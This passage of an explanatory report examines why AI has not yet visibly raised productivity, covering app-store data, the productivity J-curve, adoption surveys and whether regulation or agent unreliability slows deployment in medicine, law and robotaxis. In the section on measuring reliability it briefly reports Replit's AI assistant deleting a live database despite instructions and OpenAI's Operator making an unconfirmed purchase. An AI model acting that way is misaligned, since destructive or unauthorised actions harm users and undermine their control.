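App stores may be an example. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. They measured usage by counting the ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and that total hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

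If people spend a fixed amount of time on their phones, doubling the number of apps can't double their total use. The extra apps could still make users better off by meeting their needs more closely, but then more of the new apps should be finding at least a small audience. The economists can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or just harder to find. Their data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where competition for attention matters less.

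The gain can still appear in the totals when companies compete. If competition passes AI's savings on to customers as lower prices, statisticians who adjust for prices will record higher output, even if the companies earn no more.

### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies had been buying computers for decades, but output per hour had grown by only about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s. Growth rose to nearly 3% a year in the decade after 1995. Economists call the gap between the spending and the gains Solow's paradox.

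Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an explanation they call the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a new general-purpose technology, firms first have to redesign their processes and retrain their staff, an investment that national accounts mostly don't record.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. In the first year it assigns five of them to reorganise the business around AI. Measured output falls from $10 million to $9.5 million, so productivity seems to drop by 5%, although the five workers have produced something useful. The next year they return to their normal jobs, and the new processes raise everyone's output by 8%. Measured output rises 14%, to $10.8 million. Official figures understate the gain in the first year and overstate growth in the second, so a graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

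In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, after counting the unmeasured investment that accompanied computers and software.

Electricity took even longer to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, but American factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David traced the delay to the design of factories. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings.

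Something similar may be happening with code. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The newer codebases also used more modern programming languages, which may explain some of the difference.

The J-curve could be hiding some of AI's effect on the national figures, but hiding a lot would take a very large reorganisation. Unmeasured investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing. To hide half a percentage point of growth a year for three years, American firms would have to be spending an extra 1.5% of output on reorganisation by the third year, or about $490 billion a year. That is like every worker spending 36 minutes of a 40-hour week on it. This isn't impossible, but more than 80% of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said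 AI had had no effect on productivity. Many of them should have noticed a dip if their firms were reorganising on that scale.

### Benefits that GDP leaves out

Some of the gain may already have reached consumers without appearing in GDP. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI had given Americans $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. They offered people money to give up generative AI for a month, and the average user wanted $98. They multiplied that amount by 12 months and about 82 million users to get the total.

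The estimate is more than twenty times what OpenAI and Anthropic earned worldwide that year, but only about 0.3% of US output. It may be too high, because people usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Some users may also have included AI's value in their jobs, which GDP already partly counts.

A similar experiment by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers, published in 2019, found that the median person wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. The $98 a month for AI comes to less than $1,200 a year. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median and the second an average, but they suggest that a free product can be worth a lot to its users without transforming the economy. AI's surplus has probably grown since 2024, as more people use better models.

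### Telling a delay from a lasting limit

If the gains are only delayed, they should grow as people learn to use the tools, even when the tools themselves don't improve. The little evidence we have suggests otherwise. The model behind GitHub's autocomplete didn't change in the second half of 2022, and the gains of developers who adopted it that summer didn't grow. Early users of Claude Code gained much more after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models drove most of the growth. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew with accumulated use, but better models were arriving at the same time, and the study couldn't separate the two effects. Half a year with autocomplete is also too short to test a theory about reorganising firms.

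Following the same developers for longer would help show whether releases and downloads are just lagging. If they are, they should gradually catch up with the amount of code that people who adopted agents in 2025 are writing. If there is a lasting limit, releases will level off while the amount of code continues to rise. The GitHub data end in early 2026, only about a year after agents became widely available, so they can't settle this yet.

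Comparing firms would test the J-curve more directly. Firms that reorganise early should fall behind similar competitors for a year or two and then overtake them. If they still have no advantage after several years, a lack of reorganisation probably wasn't what held the gains back. Researchers would need to identify these firms in advance, because it is easy to look back at a successful company and find a reorganisation that seems to explain its success.

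A limit on one generation of AI may not hold for the next. If AI can do only 30% of the work, Amdahl's law caps the gain at 1.43-fold. That cap stays fixed until a model can do more of the work, such as reviewing and testing code.

The length of any delay also matters for the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Computers took more than two decades to show up clearly in productivity figures, and electricity took about four. If AI takes as long as computers did, its largest gains will appear in the 2040s. Christiano's forecast requires very rapid growth before the most powerful AI arrives, so if AGI arrives before those gains, the delay would count against him as much as a permanently small effect would.

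## How many firms use AI, and how deeply?

In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of US businesses with employees told the government they had used AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of official data. Other surveys from 2026 give figures as high as nine in ten. Much of the difference comes from how surveyors word the question and whether they count firms or workers.

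### Three wordings of one question

The US Census Bureau surveys a sample of 1.2 million businesses, each once every 12 weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". By September 2025 the share was 10%, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. When the Bureau broadened the question in November 2025 to cover AI in "any of its business functions", the share rose at once to 17.3%.

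A bakery that writes its adverts with ChatGPT would answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The adoption rate rose most among manufacturers, by 159% between the old series and the new one, compared with 47% for professional services such as law and accounting, according to a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). This makes sense if manufacturers use AI more in the office than on the production line.

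Nobody can join the two series reliably. The government shutdown halted the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, leaving a gap in the data just before the question changed. Adoption grew by about 64%, or three percentage points, a year on the old question, and has grown at an annual rate of about 49%, or eight points, on the new one.

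In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again, and it now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name seems to have made little difference so far. The share was 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the second.

Among EU firms with at least 10 employees, 7.7% used AI in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, reported in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The share barely changed from 2021 to 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, then more than doubled by 2025.

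Eurostat asks about eight specific technologies, including speech recognition, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. A firm might not think of its phone system as AI until it sees speech recognition on a list. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) estimates how much the wording matters. European firms are five times as likely to use AI for some purpose as to use it for production. Applying that ratio to American production use in early 2025 gives an adoption rate of 34% for any purpose, twice the rate the Census Bureau found when it asked about use for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's economists think the single general question explains part of the remaining gap.

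### Counting firms or counting workers

Suppose a town has ten firms, nine with 10 employees each and one with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 91% of workers work for a firm that does. Neither figure shows how many of the 910 use AI themselves.

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers. About 41% of these firms used AI in October 2026, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees. In Ireland, the Central Statistics Office found that 57.7% of large firms and 17.2% of small ones used AI in 2025.

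In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analysed about 117,000 responses to a special set of Census Bureau questions. They found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by employment raises the figure to 32%. Only about 10% of the businesses the Bureau contacted responded, so these figures could be too high or too low if AI users were more or less likely to reply than other firms.

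A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives put the share of firms using AI, weighted by employment, at 78% in November 2025. Weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's figure only from 18% to 32%, so most of the gap between the surveys must have other causes, although Allen attributes much of it to the weight that large firms get. Executives may count a few people using a chatbot as AI use, while someone filling in a government form might not. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

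Broader definitions raise the figures further. A Eurobarometer survey found that 42% of small and medium-sized European companies use AI or "algorithmic management", according to RTTNews' *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026). Algorithmic management includes software that schedules staff, even if the software uses no AI.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
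|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September 2025 | US firms | AI in producing goods or services | 10% of firms |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | US firms | AI in any business function | 18% of firms; 32% weighted by employment |
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 | US firms | AI in any business function | 24.6% of firms |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with 10 or more employees | Any of eight AI technologies | 20% of firms |
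| Eurobarometer, 2026 | Smaller EU firms | AI or algorithmic management | 42% of firms |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | US executives | Any AI | 78% weighted by employment |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, November 2025 | US workers | Generative AI at work | 41% of workers |

Employment-weighted figures better show how much of the economy AI could already be affecting, because large firms produce most of the output. They are still an upper limit on use, since a firm of 10,000 people counts as using AI even if only one team has a chatbot.

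### How much the users use it

Among American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Similarly, of the 41% of workers who used generative AI at work in late 2025, fewer than a third used it every day.

Executives also use AI lightly. More than two-thirds of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use it regularly, but their use averages only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their speed during that time, they would save 1.5 hours, or under 4% of a working week.

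Small firms can use AI often without spending much on it. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners. It found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These owners are probably keener on new tools than most, yet 73% of the AI users either used free tools or spent less than $100 a month (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026).

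Heavy users account for a large share of the activity. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that business users at the 95th percentile sent about six times as many messages as the median user. AI companies' recent revenue growth also probably came mostly from existing customers using AI more. Claude Code's revenue more than doubled in the first six weeks of 2026, but the share of American firms using AI, according to Census data, was 17.7% at the end of December and 17.5% in early February. From the end of 2025 to September 2026, that share rose by about a third, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate quadrupled.

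### What firms report about profit and productivity

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among those at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025.

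The 37% includes tiny and huge gains alike, so it could have stayed the same even if some firms had gained much more from AI. But the share attributing at least 5% of operating profit to AI, and calling its effect significant, also stayed at about 6%. The respondents are not typical, since nearly nine in ten work for organisations that regularly use AI, so the share of all firms making money from it is probably lower. Profit figures also leave out any gains that competition passes on to customers.

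Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. That fits the pattern in software, where individual gains shrink before they reach the finished product. Companies in the 6% group were about three times as likely as others to have redesigned their work around AI. This is consistent with the J-curve, but successful companies may also have more money and better managers to do this.

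Most of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect from AI, but they expected it to raise their firms' output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Their forecasts may be too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, and in 2026 only 14% said it had.

Smaller firms are more positive. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a survey in which 44% described AI's financial effect as positive and 27% had seen none. Among firms that used AI frequently, 68% had revenue growth, compared with 37% of those that rarely or never used it. PYMNTS warns that this doesn't show AI caused the growth. Growth could also lead firms to use AI more, since they have more work for it.

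Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, also found that AI adoption and labour productivity rise together. Her method is stronger than a simple comparison because it removes lasting differences between the groups she compares, but anything that raised both AI use and productivity in the same year could still produce the result. The links were strongest for image recognition and process automation, which firms were using before ChatGPT, so her result is weak evidence about chatbots.

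### People and their employers

OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, or about one in nine people in the world. Around 50 million were paying subscribers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, about 26 each. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work, so consumer surplus would make up much of the benefit.

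Some people use AI at work without any decision by their employer. In Bonney and colleagues' data, workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. So at least 5% of firms had workers using AI but reported no use in a business function.

The true number is probably higher. In the Census data, firms where workers used AI account for 41% of employment. Not everyone at these firms uses AI, so the share of workers who do should be well below 41%. But Bick, Blandin and Deming also found 41% when they surveyed workers. Either the people who fill in Census forms don't know about some of their colleagues' use, or workers who answer surveys use AI more than others do.

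### Computers, the internet and electricity at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming also compared generative AI with earlier technologies, counting from the release of the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The electricity figures come from the economic historian Paul David.

| Technology | Years after its start | Share using it |
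|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 17 (1899) | 3% of US homes had electric light; electric motors supplied under 5% of factories' mechanical power |
| Personal computer | 3 (1984) | 20% of US adults under 65; a quarter of workers used a computer at work |
| Internet | 3 (1998) | 30% of US adults under 65 |
| Generative AI | 3 (2025) | 55% of US adults under 65; 41% of workers at work |

Generative AI has spread faster than any of the other technologies in the comparison, but it was also easier to adopt. A new user in 2022 needed only a web browser, while the first IBM PC cost more than $1,500 and electricity required power stations and wiring. The comparison also measures only whether people use a technology at all. It counts a family that bought a computer in 1984 the same as someone who asks a free chatbot a question once a week, though buying the computer was a much bigger commitment.

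How old AI is also depends on where we start counting. The Census Bureau's examples of AI include machine learning and voice recognition, and firms were using both long before ChatGPT. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues) found that fewer than 6% of US firms used any of five AI-related technologies in 2018, or just over 18% when weighted by employment. Firms' adoption looks much slower when measured from 2018 than from ChatGPT's release.

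### Friction or little to gain

Many firms may have little use for AI tools, so an adoption rate of 25% doesn't necessarily mean that something is holding firms back. Suppose a landscaping firm and a law firm each pay $300,000 a year in wages. The landscapers spend 5% of their time on emails and invoices, while the lawyers spend 60% of theirs on documents. If AI saves a fifth of that time, it is worth $3,000 a year to the landscapers and $36,000 to the lawyers. If choosing a tool and training the staff takes $10,000 worth of time, the law firm recovers this in under four months, and the landscapers need more than three years. At half that cost, the landscapers would still need 20 months.

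The industries with the highest rates of AI use include professional services, finance, and information and communication. At the end of 2025, about 33% of American professional services firms and 30% of financial firms used AI, compared with 18% of all American firms. In the EU, over 60% of information and communication firms used it, according to the European Data Portal.

If unexpected obstacles were stopping firms that wanted AI, fewer firms would adopt it than had planned to. That happened in 2023. Businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a TechInformed report on a BEA paper. In late 2025, however, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. This suggests that most non-users aren't trying to adopt AI and failing. But the comparison misses obstacles that firms already know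 about, because a firm that expects its lawyers to object won't plan to adopt.

Differences between countries are the best evidence of friction in adoption. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI but only 5.2% of Romanian firms did, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Firms in both countries can buy the same tools. Denmark has more office work, but probably not eight times as much, so skills, management or language must account for some of the gap. The St. Louis Fed economists who compared American and European workers found that the mix of workers and firms' management practices explain much of the difference in AI use. If every EU country reached Denmark's rate, adoption in the EU would roughly double, but more than half of firms would still not use AI.

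A chatbot can't do landscaping, so a landscaper's decision not to use one isn't evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction about regulation and sluggishness. Low adoption for this reason is also weak evidence of how quickly the same firm would buy a system that could do most of its work, which is the case that matters for Christiano's forecast.

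## Is regulation or unreliability holding deployment back?

Landscapers may ignore chatbots because the tools have little to offer them, but firms that could gain a lot from AI have also been slow to use it. In 2021 Yudkowsky blamed law and bureaucracy, while many researchers who test AI agents blame the agents' errors. Better models make fewer errors, but they don't remove legal barriers, which only governments can change.

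If regulation is the main obstacle, AI should already have transformed lightly regulated fields, and places with loose rules should be ahead. If unreliability is the main obstacle, firms should use AI most where they can easily check its work and mistakes do little harm, regardless of regulation. Shortages of chips and power also slow deployment, but they affect everyone who uses the same models, so they can't explain the differences between fields.

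Many cases fit both explanations. Software is lightly regulated and easy to test, while reading X-rays is heavily regulated and mistakes are serious. Two kinds of work are more useful for telling the explanations apart: lightly regulated work where mistakes are serious, and easily checked work in regulated industries. Liability belongs partly to both explanations, because courts make firms pay for an AI's mistakes. One way to classify an obstacle as regulation or unreliability is to ask whether it would remain if the AI never made a mistake.

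### The case for regulation

Yudkowsky thought that small improvements fail in the economy and only inventions clever enough to get around the bureaucracy succeed. In his conversation with Christiano, he gave the example of E-gold, an early digital currency. It was already illegal, so nobody could profit from a version that worked 10% better, and it took Bitcoin to get around the regulators. Yudkowsky also imagined that the company whose AI ends the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

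The economist Eli Dourado argued the case sector by sector in *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, a 2023 essay. He started from the large sectors, because only those can change national productivity much, and asked what limits each one:

- In housing, the main cost in big cities comes from rules about land use. The internet didn't even break the hold of American estate agents, who still take nearly 6% of the price of most homes.
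- In energy, anyone who wants to build a solar farm, pipeline or power line faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits.
- In transport, the United States has banned supersonic flight over land for 50 years, and the Biden administration opposed cutting the crew of a freight train by one person.
- In health, the cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of the industry's own dysfunction.

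Dourado expected AI to disrupt media, where anyone may publish. But media is only about 2% of world output, so even if AI doubled what the industry produced at no extra cost, world output would rise by 2% once, which is less than a year of ordinary growth. He admitted he might be wrong, since as a teenager in 1998 he had watched a jerky video clip over a dial-up modem and concluded that online video would never work. But he said he would have been right to predict that it would never contribute much to economic growth.

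Carl Shulman rejected this kind of argument two years earlier, in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021). He also went through the economy by sector, but looked for work that can already be automated legally. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, and robotic factories are legal. Tesla gave up on a more fully automated factory because the robots couldn't do some tasks cheaply enough. Warehouses, restaurants, sales, finance and the internal work of software companies face few legal barriers to automation. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional can pass on an AI's advice and serve more clients. He thought highly capable chatbots working in these fields could more than double GDP.

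Yudkowsky replied that such lists leave out the disasters that fill real history. He said the same reasoning in early 2020 would have led people to predict that some country would build vaccine factories long before American regulators approved a vaccine, but no country did. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are among the most regulated tenth of the economy, and that governments had still approved the vaccines faster than ever before. He also said that past growth figures already include a normal amount of stupidity.

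Shulman's list names large fields where the law was never the main obstacle to deploying AI. Five years later, AI has clearly changed software, but it has changed warehouses, restaurants and finance far less. Something other than regulation must be slowing deployment in those fields.

### How errors compound

An agent that books a business trip has to read the calendar, compare flights, check the travel policy, and pay, among other steps. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and any error ruins the job, it has about a 36% chance of completing a 20-step booking (0.95^20).

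| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Checking each step makes an agent much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right, and an automatic test catches four-fifths of its errors and gives it one more try at each. Of every 1,000 steps, 50 go wrong at first. The test misses 10 of those, and the agent fails again on 2 of the other 40. Success per step rises to 98.8%, and the chance of finishing all 20 steps of a task rises from 36% to 79%. Programmers can write such tests easily, but nobody can quickly test whether a marketing plan is good, so the same agent would be far less useful for writing one.

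Companies that run agents seem to design around the agents' unreliability. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and found that 68% of the agents in use take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Reliability was the builders' biggest challenge.

The arithmetic assumes that errors occur at random, which is only partly true. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent attempting tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which tasks the agent always completes could hand those over without worrying about compounding errors, but it is difficult to find that out in advance.

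### Measuring reliability

METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to find a model's time horizons, the task lengths at which it should succeed 50% and 80% of the time. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. For Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in early 2026, they were at least 16 hours at 50% and about 4 hours at 80%.

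If models made errors at a constant rate throughout a task, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. The measured ratio was nearly eleven for Opus 4.5 and at least four for Mythos Preview. So the models fail on some fairly short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, and an employer can't get reliable results just by keeping jobs short.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives about seven seconds. This is an extrapolation, not a measurement, but it illustrates how little we can learn from a 50% horizon about work that has to be right nearly every time.

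Even the 80% figure can be sensitive to small differences between models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's 80% horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one.

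Success rates also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Two agents could each complete 80% of their jobs, but one might always succeed at eight of ten kinds of job and always fail at the other two, while the other succeeds 80% of the time at every kind. An employer could give a person the two kinds of job the first agent fails at, but would have to check all of the second agent's work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this consistency by scoring each task (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36.

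Rabanser and colleagues combined measures of this kind with others, such as whether an agent still succeeds after someone rewords the instructions, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. In their tests of 15 models released over two years, accuracy rose a good deal but reliability improved only slightly. The leading companies' models were about equally unreliable.

Part of that plateau may come from the formula for consistency. An agent that fails at a task every time scores 1, while one that improves until it succeeds half the time scores 0, so some of the agents may have become more useful while their consistency scores fell. Not all the other measures have this problem, though, and real failures fit the general picture of unreliable agents. Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without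 asking the user to confirm it.

Measurements from inside the AI companies best separate the effects of regulation from those of unreliability, because no regulator stops OpenAI's researchers from using OpenAI's models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares data that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI number to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

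The gap is probably smaller than those multiples suggest. METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist might do the same task up to ten times as fast, so a 9-minute task at Google may correspond to a much longer one on METR's scale. Staff may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold the success rate down. But a tenfold correction still leaves a three- to fourfold gap, even at firms with the best models, expert users and strong reasons to automate.

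METR's own tests support this. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They did much worse on work where success takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

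### Paid work that needs no licence

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, directly tests AI on lightly regulated work. It includes 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as video animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. A typical project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. Human judges compared each AI's attempt with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would have accepted the AI's version. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

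The index covers year-old models, and newer ones should do better. It also leans towards visual work and files that language models handle badly. About 18% of the attempts included corrupt or unusable files, and about 36% were incomplete. The agents nearly always failed, so the problem is inability more than unreliability. Regulation can't explain the result, because a freelancer needs no licence to make an animation.

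Customer service is a better test of whether unreliability limits deployment, because chatbots can do much of the work. Suppose a person costs a company $5 per enquiry and a chatbot costs 50 cents, but the chatbot gives a harmful answer in 5% of cases. The company saves $4.50 per enquiry, so the chatbot saves money overall if a harmful answer costs less than $90 on average. Harmful answers about opening hours cost less than that, but those about mortgages probably cost more.

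The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its chatbot had handled two-thirds of customer conversations in its first month, doing work equivalent to 700 full-time staff. In 2025 its chief executive said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and it began recruiting people again, although no law had changed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer, but only because the airline's chatbot had given the customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers.

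In his discussion with Shulman, Yudkowsky said his gloomy model allowed for companies replacing already hated customer service with even worse chatbots. Klarna's reversal suggests that customers have some power to resist this.

The regulation and unreliability explanations both correctly predict rapid adoption in software. But regulation can't explain why AI helped the company that He and colleagues studied much more with new code than with old code, because the law is the same for both.

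### Medicine

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. American regulators have since cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. Yet in 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places, and radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015, as Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine *Works in Progress*.

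Mousa describes several obstacles to deploying AI in radiology. Models often perform worse at hospitals other than the ones that supplied their training data. Regulators demand stricter evidence for software that works without a doctor, and insurers are reluctant to cover it. One study also found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, so by Amdahl's law even instant, perfect image reading would let each one do at most 1.56 times as much work.

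The cost of mistakes is probably a large part of what is holding deployment back. If AI saves a hospital $20 a scan and a missed cancer costs it $500,000, one extra missed cancer in every 25,000 scans cancels the savings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), reliability matters particularly in settings such as medicine, where a failure can cause severe harm.

Legal permission alone has not led to wide use. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a system, then called IDx-DR, that detects eye disease in people with diabetes without a doctor reading the image. Stanford researchers searched a large database of insurance claims and found only about 15,000 claims for such tests up to mid-2023, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. But Medicare, the public insurer for older people, did not set a national payment for the test until 2021. Payment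 rules would delay even an AI that never made a mistake, so Dourado's view of health care fits part of this case.

Doctors adopt AI much faster when they can check it easily. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes, which the doctor then corrects. In one large medical group in California, 7,260 doctors used a scribe in about 2.6 million consultations over 63 weeks. This saved them roughly 15,800 hours of writing, or 22 seconds per consultation. So heavy regulation doesn't stop AI from spreading through an industry, but giving AI the tasks that are easiest to hand over may not save much time.

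### Legal work

Only a licensed lawyer can represent a client in most American courts, which protects lawyers from competition by an AI that sells legal advice directly. But lawyers can use AI themselves, as Shulman pointed out, and many do. Harvey, a start-up that sells AI to law firms, passed $100 million in annualized revenue in August 2025.

The main difficulty for legal AI tools has been accuracy. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested AI research tools from the leading legal publishers and found that the tools gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Judges in several countries have punished lawyers for citing cases that an AI invented. Lawyers have to check every citation, which reduces the time the tools save.

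England offers a rare example of a regulator allowing an AI-based law firm, though unreliability still limits what the AI can do. In May 2025 its regulator of solicitors authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. The regulator said that the system would not propose relevant case law, because language models are especially prone to error there. Named solicitors remain responsible for what the system produces.

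### Self-driving taxis

Self-driving taxis are strictly regulated, and their mistakes can kill. Alphabet's Waymo, the largest American operator, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas and aiming for a million a week by the end of the year. At about $20 a ride, 400,000 rides a week come to roughly $400 million a year, or 0.001% of US output.

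Arizona had some of the loosest rules, and its governor allowed cars with nobody inside in March 2018. Waymo was still working on the technology, and didn't open its driverless service to the general public near Phoenix until October 2020. California requires permits from two separate agencies, but it had about two-thirds of Waymo's 2,500 cars in late 2025, evidently because Waymo cared more about dense, wealthy cities than about light regulation.

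Proving that driverless cars are safe also takes a lot of driving. The United States has just over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so researchers at RAND, a policy institute, calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By the company's own comparison, they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers.

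Given that record, the law is a bigger obstacle than unreliability in some places. State law in New York, home to the country's best-known taxi market, effectively requires a human driver, however safe the AI is. Early in 2026 the governor proposed allowing driverless services outside New York City, then withdrew the plan.

In his 2023 post *self driving car bets*, Christiano thought that technology and regulation were both mature enough for deployment, so the date when driverless taxis reached ten cities depended on many accidents of history. He also thought better technology would make deployment significantly faster. Waymo's growth since then supports him, because it has happened mostly under rules that already existed.

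### What firms say

When the US Census Bureau asked firms why they didn't plan to use AI, by far the most common answer was that it didn't apply to their business. In Eurostat's surveys, firms that had considered AI and decided against it most often cited a lack of expertise, though many also mentioned unclear legal consequences and data protection.

Firms and people that already use AI complain more about errors. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, nearly a third of respondents said inaccurate AI had caused their organisation some harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people worldwide, whose most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking its output.

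The reasons firms give are weak evidence, because a manager who has never tried a tool can only guess what would go wrong. But they suggest that firms first have to see a use for AI and find someone who understands it, and that errors become the main complaint once people rely on it.

### Comparing countries

Law doesn't seem to explain most of the differences in adoption. Danish firms adopt AI at eight times the rate of Romanian firms, even though both countries are subject to the EU's AI and data protection laws. Robotaxis have also grown to a similar scale under very different legal systems. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo had reported that April.

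Bans do have an effect. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians also began using more tools that disguise their location. Bans on online software are much easier to evade than bans on driverless cars or unlicensed drugs.

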